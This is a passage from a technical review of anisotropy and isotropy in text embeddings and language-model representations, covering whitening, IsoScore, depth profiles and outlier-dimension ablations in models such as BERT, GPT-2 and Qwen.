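In the extreme case, the set has no more vectors than dimensions. Some of the estimated variances are then zero, and one has to drop those directions to avoid dividing by zero. If the $N$ vectors are otherwise in general position, whitening the remaining directions gives every pair the same cosine, $-1/(N-1)$, so the cosines no longer contain any information about which texts resemble each other.

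Forooghi and colleagues tested how whitening affects classification. They trained linear classifiers on sentence embeddings from eight models, using seven datasets with tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 comparisons. They write that accuracy fell without exception, but one model gained 0.14 points on one dataset. The table shows average accuracies for five of the models, with five variants of whitening averaged together. AnglE-LLaMA is a LLaMA model fine-tuned for text similarity.

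| Model | Dimensions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.47 | 76.28 | −3.2 |
| Sentence-BERT | 768 | 81.67 | 77.61 | −4.1 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 1,536 | 84.45 | 77.29 | −7.2 |
| AnglE-LLaMA | 4,096 | 84.30 | 70.45 | −13.9 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.45 | 66.24 | −15.2 |

The losses from whitening grow with the number of dimensions, and sample size probably explains much of this. LLaMA lost 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with more than 8,000 sentences, but about 29 on the one with 5,956 and about 30 on the one with 3,777, which has fewer sentences than LLaMA has dimensions. On MRPC, the smallest dataset, LLaMA lost only 5 points, but its accuracy after whitening, 66.81, is roughly what one would get by always answering "paraphrase", because about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases.

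Too few samples cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because BERT lost about two points even on the three largest datasets, which have some 13 or 14 sentences per dimension. A linear classifier could in principle undo any invertible linear transformation, so the loss on those datasets must come more from how the classifier learns than from missing information. The experiment also shows that greater isotropy does not guarantee higher accuracy. Whitening raised LLaMA 2's IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread on a scale from 0 to 1, from almost 0 to almost 1, while average accuracy fell from 81.39 to 66.40.

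### When a correction still pays

The best recent evidence is *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), which compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets. The encoders ranged from small sentence models to 7-billion-parameter language models, and the datasets covered sentence similarity, paraphrase and inference. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single dimension held more than 1 per cent of the total variance. Nine encoders were crowded, and the other ten were well spread.

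On the well-spread encoders, the best alternative to cosine raised the evaluation score, itself a rank correlation, by an average of 0.001, which is negligible in practice. On the crowded encoders, using rank correlation instead of cosine to compare vectors raised the score by 0.053. Measures that add up absolute differences between coordinates also did better than cosine, because they do not square large values. Scaling all vectors to length 1 beforehand made almost no difference, so the gain does not come from information in the vectors' lengths.

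An encoder's training usually determines whether it is crowded or well spread. Eight of the nine crowded encoders were plain language models such as GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. The ninth, E5-Mistral, is crowded despite contrastive training, and it also gained from the alternatives. Multilingual BERT is a plain language model but is well spread, and it did not gain. Across all 19 encoders, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the largest dimension's share of the variance. The linear correlation was 0.95 for that share and 0.69 for the average random cosine, though GPT-2, with 41 per cent of its variance in one dimension, accounts for some of the difference.

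Parupudi then removed the ten strongest principal components from each encoder's vectors, much as all-but-the-top does. On the crowded encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine shrank by 87 per cent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 per cent. Correcting the vectors therefore helped more than changing the measure (a gain of 0.093 against 0.053). On the well-spread encoders, the same step lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because the strongest directions in those encoders carry useful information.

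The share of variance in the largest dimension is a quick first check when choosing a method. The 1 per cent threshold is only a rough guide, since it is about 8 times an even share in 768 dimensions and 41 times in 4,096. Parupudi did not test standardization or whitening. Standardization gives every dimension the same variance, which removes the imbalance this check detects, so it would probably help the same encoders. But none of the tested corrections made the crowded encoders competitive. Even with ten directions removed, they averaged 0.417, far below the 0.602 that cosine reached on the well-spread encoders, so a model trained for similarity is usually the better choice where one is available.

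Corrections still matter when researchers need a language model's own internal vectors or have no suitable embedding model. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), for instance, uses truncated whitening to choose training examples for language models.

These corrections can also help on tasks other than ranking pairs of texts. Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026), in *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, studied anomaly detection, the task of flagging texts that come from a different distribution than the training set. They found that embeddings from similarity-trained models suit standard detectors better, and that a simple post-processing step can significantly improve detection beyond what the choice of model achieves. This is compatible with Parupudi's result because many detectors rely on distances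 and make assumptions about the shape of the whole cloud of embeddings, so an uneven spread that barely affects the ranking of pairs by cosine can still cause them to make errors.

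## How to measure isotropy: from average cosine to IsoScore

In Parupudi's comparison of 19 encoders, the largest dimension's share of the variance predicted which encoders needed a correction better than the average cosine between random pairs, which depends mostly on the mean. But many researchers have used average cosine, or Mu and Viswanath's partition score, to show that a treatment made a space more isotropic. IsoScore, which depends only on how the variance is spread, leads to different conclusions about BERT and GPT-2. Measurements on newer models show that the choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of score.

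### What centering does to the older measures

Subtracting the mean from almost any cloud of points brings its average cosine to about zero, however uneven the variance. This happens even with a needle-shaped cloud in three dimensions with variances of 100, 1 and 1. A low average cosine after centering is therefore no evidence that a cloud has become more isotropic in the strict sense.

Training a model to lower the average cosine has much the same effect as centering. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT with CosReg, a penalty that adds each batch's average cosine to the loss. The penalty moved the mean towards zero, mostly by changing a single dimension. The last layers still scored 0.004 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 means equal variance in every direction.

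The partition score also depends on the mean, but centering affects it less predictably. For a roughly Gaussian cloud of $N$ vectors with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$Z(c) \approx N \exp\big(c \cdot \mu + \tfrac12 c^\top \Sigma c\big) .$$

With the mean removed, the ratio of the smallest $Z(c)$ to the largest is about $\exp(-(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min})/2)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances along the principal components. The centred needle scores $3 \times 10^{-22}$. Shrinking every vector to a hundredth of its length would raise the score to 0.995 without changing the needle's shape.

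Centering brings the partition score to its maximum only when the variances are small. Rudman and colleagues write that it brings both measures to their maximum, but their own tests include centered clouds for which the partition score falls towards zero. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found that centering raised the partition score from 0.00005 to 0.010 for BERT embeddings and from 0.000003 to 0.015 for RoBERTa, but lowered it from about $10^{-174}$ to $10^{-220}$ for GPT-2. A sum of exponentials depends almost entirely on its largest terms, so a few extreme tokens can determine the score, and subtracting the mean may move those tokens farther from the origin.

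### How IsoScore works

IsoScore compares the variances along the principal components with a list of equal variances. For vectors in $n$ dimensions, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Rotate the vectors onto their principal components, so that no two coordinates are correlated.
2. List the variances of the new coordinates, $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n)$.
3. Rescale the list to length $\sqrt{n}$, which is the length of a list of $n$ ones: $v = \sqrt{n}\,\lambda / \|\lambda\|$.
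4. Measure the distance from $v$ to the list of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, and divide by the largest distance possible. The result is the isotropy defect, $\delta = \|v - \mathbf{1}\| / \sqrt{2(n - \sqrt{n})}$.
5. Convert the defect into the fraction of dimensions in use, $\phi = \big(n - \delta^2(n - \sqrt{n})\big)^2 / n^2$.
6. Stretch this fraction, which runs from $1/n$ to 1, so that it runs from 0 to 1: $\iota = (n\phi - 1)/(n - 1)$.

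These steps reduce to a much simpler formula. Let $P$ be the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares:

$$P = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

The coordinates of $v$ add up to $\sqrt{nP}$, and both $v$ and the list of ones have squared length $n$, so

$$\|v - \mathbf{1}\|^2 = 2n - 2\sqrt{nP} .$$

Dividing by $2(n - \sqrt{n})$ gives $\delta^2$, and therefore $n - \delta^2(n - \sqrt{n}) = \sqrt{nP}$. Step 5 then gives $\phi = P/n$, and step 6 gives

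$$\iota = \frac{P - 1}{n - 1} .$$

For the needle, the variances add up to 102 and their squares to 10,002, so $P$ is 10,404/10,002, or 1.04, and the IsoScore is 0.04/2, or 0.02.

$P$ is an effective number of dimensions, which physicists call the participation ratio. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, $P$ equals $k$. An IsoScore of 0.5 means the variance is as concentrated as if about half the dimensions shared it equally. The rotation in step 1 is unnecessary because both sums can be computed from the original covariance matrix. The variances after rotation add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all its entries.

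### The six tests

Rudman and colleagues list six properties that a measure of isotropy should have and test five measures for them on artificial data. One measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. A curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it occupies three-dimensional space. Another measure is the share of variance in the first few principal components. IsoScore passes all six tests, and the table gives the results for the other four measures.

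| Required property | Test data | Average cosine | Partition score | Intrinsic dimension | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the mean has no effect | Round cloud in 10 dimensions, with means from 0 to 20 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Multiplying all variances by one number has no effect | Round cloud in 5 dimensions, with variances from 1 to 25 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The score falls to 0 as one variance outgrows the rest | 10 dimensions, one variance rising from 1 to 75 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
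| Rotation has no effect | 2 dimensions with a correlation of 0.8 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The score rises in proportion to the dimensions in use | 25 dimensions, with 1 to 25 in use | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A small part of the cloud does not decide the score | A line and a ball in 3 dimensions | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The tests follow from the definition behind IsoScore, so passing them shows that the score measures strict isotropy but doesn't show that strict isotropy is useful. Some of the failures also depend on the test data. Average cosine fails the second test because the cloud has a mean of 3 in every dimension. If the cloud were centred, multiplying all the variances by the same number would leave the average cosine at zero.

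IsoScore's success in the sixth test depends partly on how spread out the line is relative to the ball. Rudman and colleagues mix 1,000 points from a line with a growing number from a ball, and expect a score of 0.5 when the two groups have the same number of points. If both groups have the same centre and the ball has a variance of 1 in each direction, the formula gives 0.5 only when the variance along the line is 3. When that variance is 100, the score is 0.02, even though half the points still form an isotropic ball.

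A much smaller group of tokens can have the same effect if its values are large enough. For example, 768 dimensions that each have a variance of 1 give an IsoScore of 1. If one dimension instead equals 1,000 for 1 per cent of the tokens and 0 for the rest, its variance becomes 9,900 and the score falls to 0.0002. The low score correctly reflects that one direction holds most of the variance, but it cannot show that only 1 per cent of the tokens have large values in that direction.

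### BERT, GPT-2 and the size of the sample

Rudman and colleagues computed IsoScore for every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. No layer reached 0.18, which corresponds to 139 effective dimensions out of 768. GPT and GPT-2 scored so low that most of their variance must lie along a single direction. IsoScore did not fall significantly with depth in any of the four models, so the average cosine rises in higher layers more because the offset grows than because the spread becomes more uneven.

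The IsoScore paper also concludes that contextual embeddings do not necessarily form a narrow cone. This is true by definition, because a low IsoScore is compatible with any mean embedding. The paper reports lower average cosines than earlier studies and attributes the difference to sampling noise, since it used 250,000 pairs and earlier studies used as few as 1,000. But the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so noise cannot explain large differences. Differences in the text or in the choice of tokens are more likely explanations.

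IsoScore itself needs a large sample. Rudman and Eickhoff later found that it comes out too low unless the vectors greatly outnumber the dimensions. Their test cloud has 768 dimensions with variances of 10, 6, 4, 4 and then 1 for all the rest, and a true score of about 0.87. A standard approximation for Gaussian data shows the size of the error. If $P$ is the true effective dimension and $N$ the number of vectors, the sample gives roughly

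$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{N} .$$

In the test cloud $P$ is 666, so a sample of 700 vectors would give an effective dimension of about 341 and an IsoScore of 0.44, half the true value. The error depends on how large $N$ is relative to $P$, not relative to the number of dimensions. For a cloud with five effective dimensions, 700 vectors would give an estimate of 4.96. Small samples therefore make nearly isotropic spaces look uneven, but they do not explain the very low scores of language models.

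Rudman and Eickhoff's remedy is IsoScore\*, which replaces the covariance matrix of a small sample, $\Sigma_X$, with a weighted average:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1 - \zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S .$$

Here $\Sigma_S$ comes from a much larger sample, and $\zeta$, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. The rest of the calculation is the same, and $\zeta = 0$ gives the ordinary IsoScore. In their test, this made the score far more stable, even for 700 vectors. They needed a stable score for training, where a model processes only a small batch of text at each step.

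### Clusters instead of a single cone

Vectors with a low IsoScore can form several separate clusters rather than one elongated cloud. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them. The paper argues that isotropy exists within this structure. After each cluster's mean was subtracted from its vectors, the average cosine was close to zero.

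Several separate clusters produce high cosines between random pairs if their centres all lie on the same side of the origin, even if each cluster is perfectly round. They also produce a low IsoScore. For example, two clusters in 768 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction and with centres 60 units apart, have a combined variance of 901 along the line between their centres. Their combined IsoScore is 0.003, although each cluster on its own would score 1. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy and clusters are incompatible in general.

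The evidence that real clusters are round is much weaker than the evidence that they exist. Subtracting a cluster's mean brings its average cosine to about zero whatever its shape, just as centering does for the whole cloud. Rajaee and Pilehvar repeated the test with the partition score, grouping the vectors by k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres. When they increased the number of clusters from one to twenty, the score rose from 0.010 to 0.262 for BERT and from 0.015 to 0.603 for RoBERTa. This increase is also uncertain evidence of roundness, because vectors in smaller clusters lie closer to their centres, and shrinking a cloud raises the partition score even if its shape stays the same.

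GPT-2 did not fit the pattern. With twenty clusters its score was still about $10^{-47}$, and a plot of the centred clusters showed the vectors spread along a line. Rajaee and Pilehvar point out that the average cosine between random pairs of such vectors is near zero, even though the vectors are anisotropic. Computing IsoScore within each cluster would be a better test if each had enough vectors, because neither the mean nor the scale affects it.

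Researchers have nonetheless built on the claim of local isotropy. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) takes it as a sign that transformers can already use the full expressive capacity of their embedding space, but near-zero cosines alone cannot establish this. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) extends the claim to sentence embeddings of invoices, which it describes as almost perfectly isotropic after class or cluster means are subtracted. Near-zero cosines alone cannot establish that either. The invoice study also found a clear case of collapse with longer input texts, where the effective dimension of DeBERTa's summary vectors fell from 10 to 1 and their cosines rose above 0.99. The first principal component then mostly reflected the vectors' lengths.

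### Depth profiles and intrinsic dimension

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) extended the measurements to larger models. They centred the vectors of each layer and measured anisotropy as the first principal component's share of the variance. If this share is $s$, the effective dimension $P$ lies between $1/s$ and $1/s^2$, so a share of one half gives an effective dimension between two and four.

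They applied the measure to Wikipedia text in models that read in both directions (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) and in decoders, which use only the preceding words. The decoders included GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon, Llama 2 and OPT, with up to 13 billion parameters. Anisotropy was fairly even across the layers of the bidirectional models. In the decoders, it followed a bell-shaped curve, peaking in the middle layers. In Bloom and Pythia models, it grew during training and then levelled off.

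The bell shape is consistent with GPT-2's average cosines, which are highest in the last layer, because the cosines mostly reflect the offset and Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the offset before measuring. This may also be why Scott and colleagues placed the peak of anisotropy in the middle layers when they defended their raw cosines. A peak in Razzhigaev and colleagues' measure is weak evidence of how much a common offset compresses the cosines in later layers.

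Razzhigaev and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension with a method called TwoNN, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a surface of dimension $d$, the proportion of points whose ratio exceeds $r$ is $r^{-d}$. On a line, half the points have a ratio above 2, but in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does. TwoNN estimates $d$ from how quickly this proportion falls as $r$ increases. Averaged over layers, the estimate rose sharply early in training and then declined, and two other local estimators gave similar results. Razzhigaev and colleagues interpreted this as expansion followed by compression.

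Intrinsic dimension and IsoScore can give different results because intrinsic dimension depends on close neighbours and IsoScore on the whole cloud. A thin needle and a round ball in three dimensions both have an intrinsic dimension of 3, but the needle has a much lower IsoScore. A curve that winds through the whole space can have a high IsoScore and an intrinsic dimension of 1. When Rudman and Eickhoff trained models to raise or lower IsoScore\*, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension moved in the same direction, though this does not always happen.

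### Sudden drops in isotropy

In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) computed IsoScore at every layer of decoders answering multiple-choice questions. They used the vector of the last token in each prompt, from which the model predicts the answer letter. IsoScore was about 0.004 in the early layers, rose to about 0.012 in the middle or later layers, and then dropped suddenly from one layer to the next. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, scores of 0.004 and 0.012 correspond to about 17 and 50 effective dimensions.

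Vectors for questions with the same answer letter formed clusters at the drop. The table shows how accurately the answer could be read from the layers just before and after the drop, on one of the four question sets. The last column gives the rank correlation between the change in the logarithm of IsoScore and the model's accuracy, across question sets and prompt formats. A negative value means larger drops went with higher accuracy.

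| Model | Layers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 26 to 27 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.78 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 14 to 15 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.92 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 23 to 24 | 0.33 | 0.96 | −0.90 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16 to 17 | 0.47 | 0.89 | −0.82 |
| Mistral, 7B | 18 to 19 | 0.58 | 0.78 | −0.92 |

Across all five models the correlation was −0.84, but for the change in intrinsic dimension it was only 0.03. This would make sense if the drop comes from clusters moving apart, which adds variance along a few directions but hardly changes the distances between close neighbours.

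Coskun and colleagues also tried to prevent the drop by removing the ten strongest principal components. This made little difference in the two or three layers before the drop, but in the layer just after it, accuracy fell by up to 40 per cent. Qwen 3 lost little because it formed the clusters again in later layers. They conclude that the drop is causally relevant to performance, but the procedure probably deleted the answer, because the centres of four answer clusters differ along at most three directions, and these are among the strongest components once the clusters are far apart. The result therefore shows that performance depends on the information in those directions, not that it depends on low isotropy. Coskun and colleagues also chose the transition layers partly by inspecting the curves, and some models had more than one transition.

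Their profile is nearly the reverse of Razzhigaev and colleagues', with isotropy rising towards the middle layers instead of falling. The choice of tokens may explain the difference. Razzhigaev and colleagues included tokens from all positions, and in many decoders a few tokens, often the first, have extremely large values in the middle layers. Such values can dominate the variance, as the example with 1 per cent of tokens shows. The last token of a long prompt rarely has them. A depth profile is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it was measured on.

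### Token tables and truncated embeddings

A language model's lowest level is a table with one static vector for each token in the vocabulary. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared these tables in six models. The first two columns of numbers below come from that paper. The third column is the square root of the second. It estimates the mean vector's length as a fraction of the typical vector's length, assuming all the vectors are equally long.

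| Model | Length of mean | Average cosine | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The length of the mean, given in the first column, depends on the scale of the vectors. If every vector were ten times as long, the mean would be too, but no angle would change. Shravan concludes from this column that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, leaving aside SmolLM2. But GPT-OSS-120B's low average cosine suggests that its vectors are very long, about 100 units, and that its offset relative to their length is no larger than Gemma's. SmolLM2 has by far the largest relative offset, and the other five models have ratios similar to or below word2vec's 0.34.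 Neither measure shows how evenly the variance is spread.

A model with a low IsoScore might have many dimensions it does not need. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on six embedding models and 26 retrieval and classification tasks in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*. Deleting a random half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10 per cent. E5-Mistral kept 90 per cent of its performance with only the first 10 per cent of its dimensions.

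Uneven use of the space did not explain this. Takeshita and colleagues trained T5 contrastively and tested versions saved during training. IsoScore and performance both rose, but the shortened embeddings kept about the same fraction of the full embeddings' performance. The correlation between that fraction and IsoScore was −0.47. The test is limited because IsoScore stayed between about 0.07 and 0.08. Outlier dimensions did not explain the result either, since removing them had about the same effect as removing other dimensions in five of the six models. Takeshita and colleagues found that many dimensions slightly lower performance, including 430 of the 1,024 in E5-large on the classification tasks, so deleting dimensions at random removes harmful ones along with useful ones.

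A simpler reason why IsoScore poorly predicts the effect of truncation is geometric. Rotating a cloud of embeddings leaves its IsoScore unchanged but can completely change what each coordinate contains. If a cloud has five effective dimensions that run diagonally across a thousand coordinates, half the coordinates still capture all five. Truncation also does little damage to a perfectly isotropic cloud. For two unrelated vectors in 1,024 dimensions, dropping a random half of the coordinates typically changes the cosine by only about 0.03. Embeddings can therefore tolerate heavy truncation whether their IsoScore is high or low.

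## What the outlier dimensions do inside the model, from BERT to current language models

Takeshita and colleagues found that deleting outlier dimensions from finished embeddings usually made no more difference than deleting any other dimensions. Deleting them while the model is still computing can do far more damage. Setting 48 parameters to zero in RoBERTa ruins its predictions, yet GPT-2 and XLNet predict almost the same words after losing the rogue dimensions of their last layer. These results differ mostly because the researchers removed the dimensions at different places in the model. Larger models also have huge values at a few tokens, which are easy to confuse with outlier dimensions but have almost no effect on the average random cosine.

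### Zeroing two dimensions of BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outliers in BERT's parameters instead of its vectors, specifically in the scale $g_i$ and shift $b_i$ of the LayerNorm at the end of each layer. They counted a dimension as an outlier if both parameters were at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such dimensions, 308 and 381, though these numbers differ between releases of the model. For RoBERTa, they lowered the threshold to two standard deviations.

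To disable a dimension, they set its $g_i$ and $b_i$ to zero in every layer, a total of 24 parameters in a 12-layer model. They then measured the model's loss when filling in masked words in Wikipedia text.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Loss of full model | Random dimensions zeroed | Outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
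| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. For RoBERTa, it rises from about 7 to about 2,600. The damage depends on the same dimension having large parameters in layer after layer, not just on their size. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same number of parameters in BERT-base but picked those with the largest $b_i$ anywhere in the model, the loss rose only to 3.42.

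Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and then zeroed both outliers. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated this, and accuracy on the inference task MNLI fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. But when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outliers before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points. Fine-tuning can evidently compensate for the missing dimensions. This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the dimensions are dispensable, because even a BERT with random weights learns these tasks fairly well.

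Current models can be just as fragile. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer above the input and tested two models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. For each subject, they chose the dimension whose removal lowered the score most. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters fell from 73.3 to 22.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing, and Gemma 2 with 2 billion fell from 56.5 to 42.0 per cent. Chance inflates these losses, because each choice was made from several thousand dimensions using only 50 questions. It could account for a good part of Gemma's loss, but not of Qwen's.

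### Why the ablations disagree

*All Bark and No Bite* removed one dimension from one layer at a time, and only in the last four layers. Its clearest result, that the dimensions dominating cosine similarity hardly affect predictions, comes from the final layer. Kovaleva and colleagues likewise found that zeroing both of BERT's outliers in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model. Zeroing them in the last two layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and zeroing them in all twelve raised it to 4.53. When they zeroed two dimensions in every layer of XLNet, its loss also rose, from 5.2 to 8.4.

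A value in the final layer affects only the scores of the output words, while a value in an earlier layer affects all later computation, including the other dimensions through LayerNorm. If one coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector is 180 and the others have a standard deviation of 0.77, as in XLNet's last layer, LayerNorm divides the vector by about 6.5. Without the large coordinate, it would divide by 0.77, and the other coordinates would be about 8.5 times larger. An outlier can thus be indispensable in the middle of a model even if it contains no information about the token. Replacing the outlier with its average instead of zero would separate the effect on scaling from the loss of token information, but neither study did this.

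Removing outliers from finished vectors avoids the problem. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* compares linear classifiers trained on BERT and RoBERTa sentence vectors with and without the outliers. On three classification tasks, the best accuracy changed by at most half a point.

The results for GPT-2 conflict less than those for XLNet, because zeroing one dimension throughout the model raised GPT-2's loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the small increase to the model's size, since they used the large GPT-2, with 770 million parameters. Their intervention was also milder for GPT-2. They zeroed only what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream (the running total that residual connections carry from layer to layer), so the attention blocks could still write to the dimension. However, disabling six dimensions at once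 multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by more than 300.

The two studies also used different measures. Kovaleva and colleagues measured how much worse the predictions became. Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much the predictions changed, for better or worse, and plotted each dimension's share of the total change across all dimensions, so their results do not show the size of the harm. The safest reading is that a rogue dimension in the last layer can dominate cosine similarity and have little other effect, while the model may depend on rogue dimensions in the middle layers.

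### Position, frequency and task labels

Researchers have proposed several kinds of information that these dimensions might encode. *Positional Artefacts* suggests that they encode the token's position. From the fourth position on, dimension 588 has the largest value in 99.8 per cent of RoBERTa's positional embeddings. The paper also reports that the outlier dimensions contributed far more than the average dimension to a linear probe trained to predict a token's position. It measured contribution as the size of the coordinate multiplied by its weight. However, the probe had no bias term and would use a large, nearly constant coordinate in place of one, so a high contribution does not show that the dimension encodes position.

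A retraining experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. A RoBERTa trained with positional embeddings developed an outlier that held the largest value in 82.6 per cent of its vectors, while one trained without them developed no outliers. But the second model could not use word order and had a perplexity of 354, against 4.3 for the first, so it may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed a trained BERT's input embeddings at the outlier dimensions, the large values still appeared in later layers, so the outliers in that trained model do not come directly from the input.

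Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of a token's value in BERT's outlier dimensions 308 and 381 correlates with how common the token is, far more than in random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also does the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but removing the dimension harms word prediction more near the top. Tokens with large outlier values also attract attention from most other tokens in the text. In an example from the tenth layer, this attention pattern disappeared when the researchers zeroed the outliers. Some of the damage from removing outliers may therefore come from attention heads losing their usual targets.

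To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERTs from the same initial weights. In the first, removing the worst outlier cut accuracy on MNLI from 79.6 to 66.9 per cent. The second was trained on text in which random rare tokens replaced many of the common ones, and removing its worst outlier cut accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.8 to 74.4. This supports the frequency explanation, although the altered text also weakened the model. The third was trained on text with about a tenth as many separator tokens, which are among the most frequent. Removing its worst outlier cut accuracy from 79.2 to 47.4 per cent, a larger drop than in the first model, whereas the drop should have been smaller if frequent separators made outliers worse. Word frequency cannot explain every outlier, because the team also found two in a Vision Transformer, which processes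 images. Removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent.

Fine-tuning can give an outlier dimension a new function. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. They then predicted each answer from only the dimension with the largest variance, based on whether its value was above or below a threshold.

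| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 |

In GPT-2, the three largest outliers were the same dimensions before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had put the answer into a dimension that was already large. BERT sometimes stored the answer in a smaller outlier. On a question-answering task, predicting from its largest outlier alone lost more than 22 per cent of the full model's accuracy, but predicting from its fifth largest lost only 0.56 per cent. A task with two answers needs only one direction to separate them, and fine-tuning tends to spread the two groups apart along it. The result therefore shows where fine-tuned models store an answer, but it doesn't show that the dimension encoded anything about the task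 before fine-tuning.

### A preference for common words in the last layer

Newer models also have outlier dimensions in their last layers. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that predict the next word. They ranked the absolute values of all dimensions over 50,000 texts and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1 per cent. Each model has between 4 and 38 such dimensions in the last layer, and most of these are not outliers in earlier layers.

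Zeroing all the outlier dimensions at once lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in Pythia-12B and from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen 2.5 14B, but barely affected OPT-13B or Gemma 2 9B. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, most often *the*.

This happens because, in most of the models, the weights that turn the last-layer vector into scores for common words match the outlier dimensions. In Pythia, the 36 outliers together add about 5 to the score of *the*, which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a word that gets nothing from them. They add this even when another word is correct. When the model predicts *States*, the other 5,084 dimensions raise that word's score enough to overcome the advantage of *the*. The outliers thus act like a constant that favours common words, and the other dimensions adapt the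 prediction to the context.

In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the score cancel out, much as they seem to in GPT-2 and XLNet. Only five of the eight models showed the preference for common words.

Puccetti and colleagues saw the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted more common words once they removed the outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier explain the difference. The choice of layers may matter as well. Zeroing dimensions throughout BERT disrupts the whole computation, and a model that can no longer use the context may well predict common words instead.

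### How a feed-forward block creates a spike

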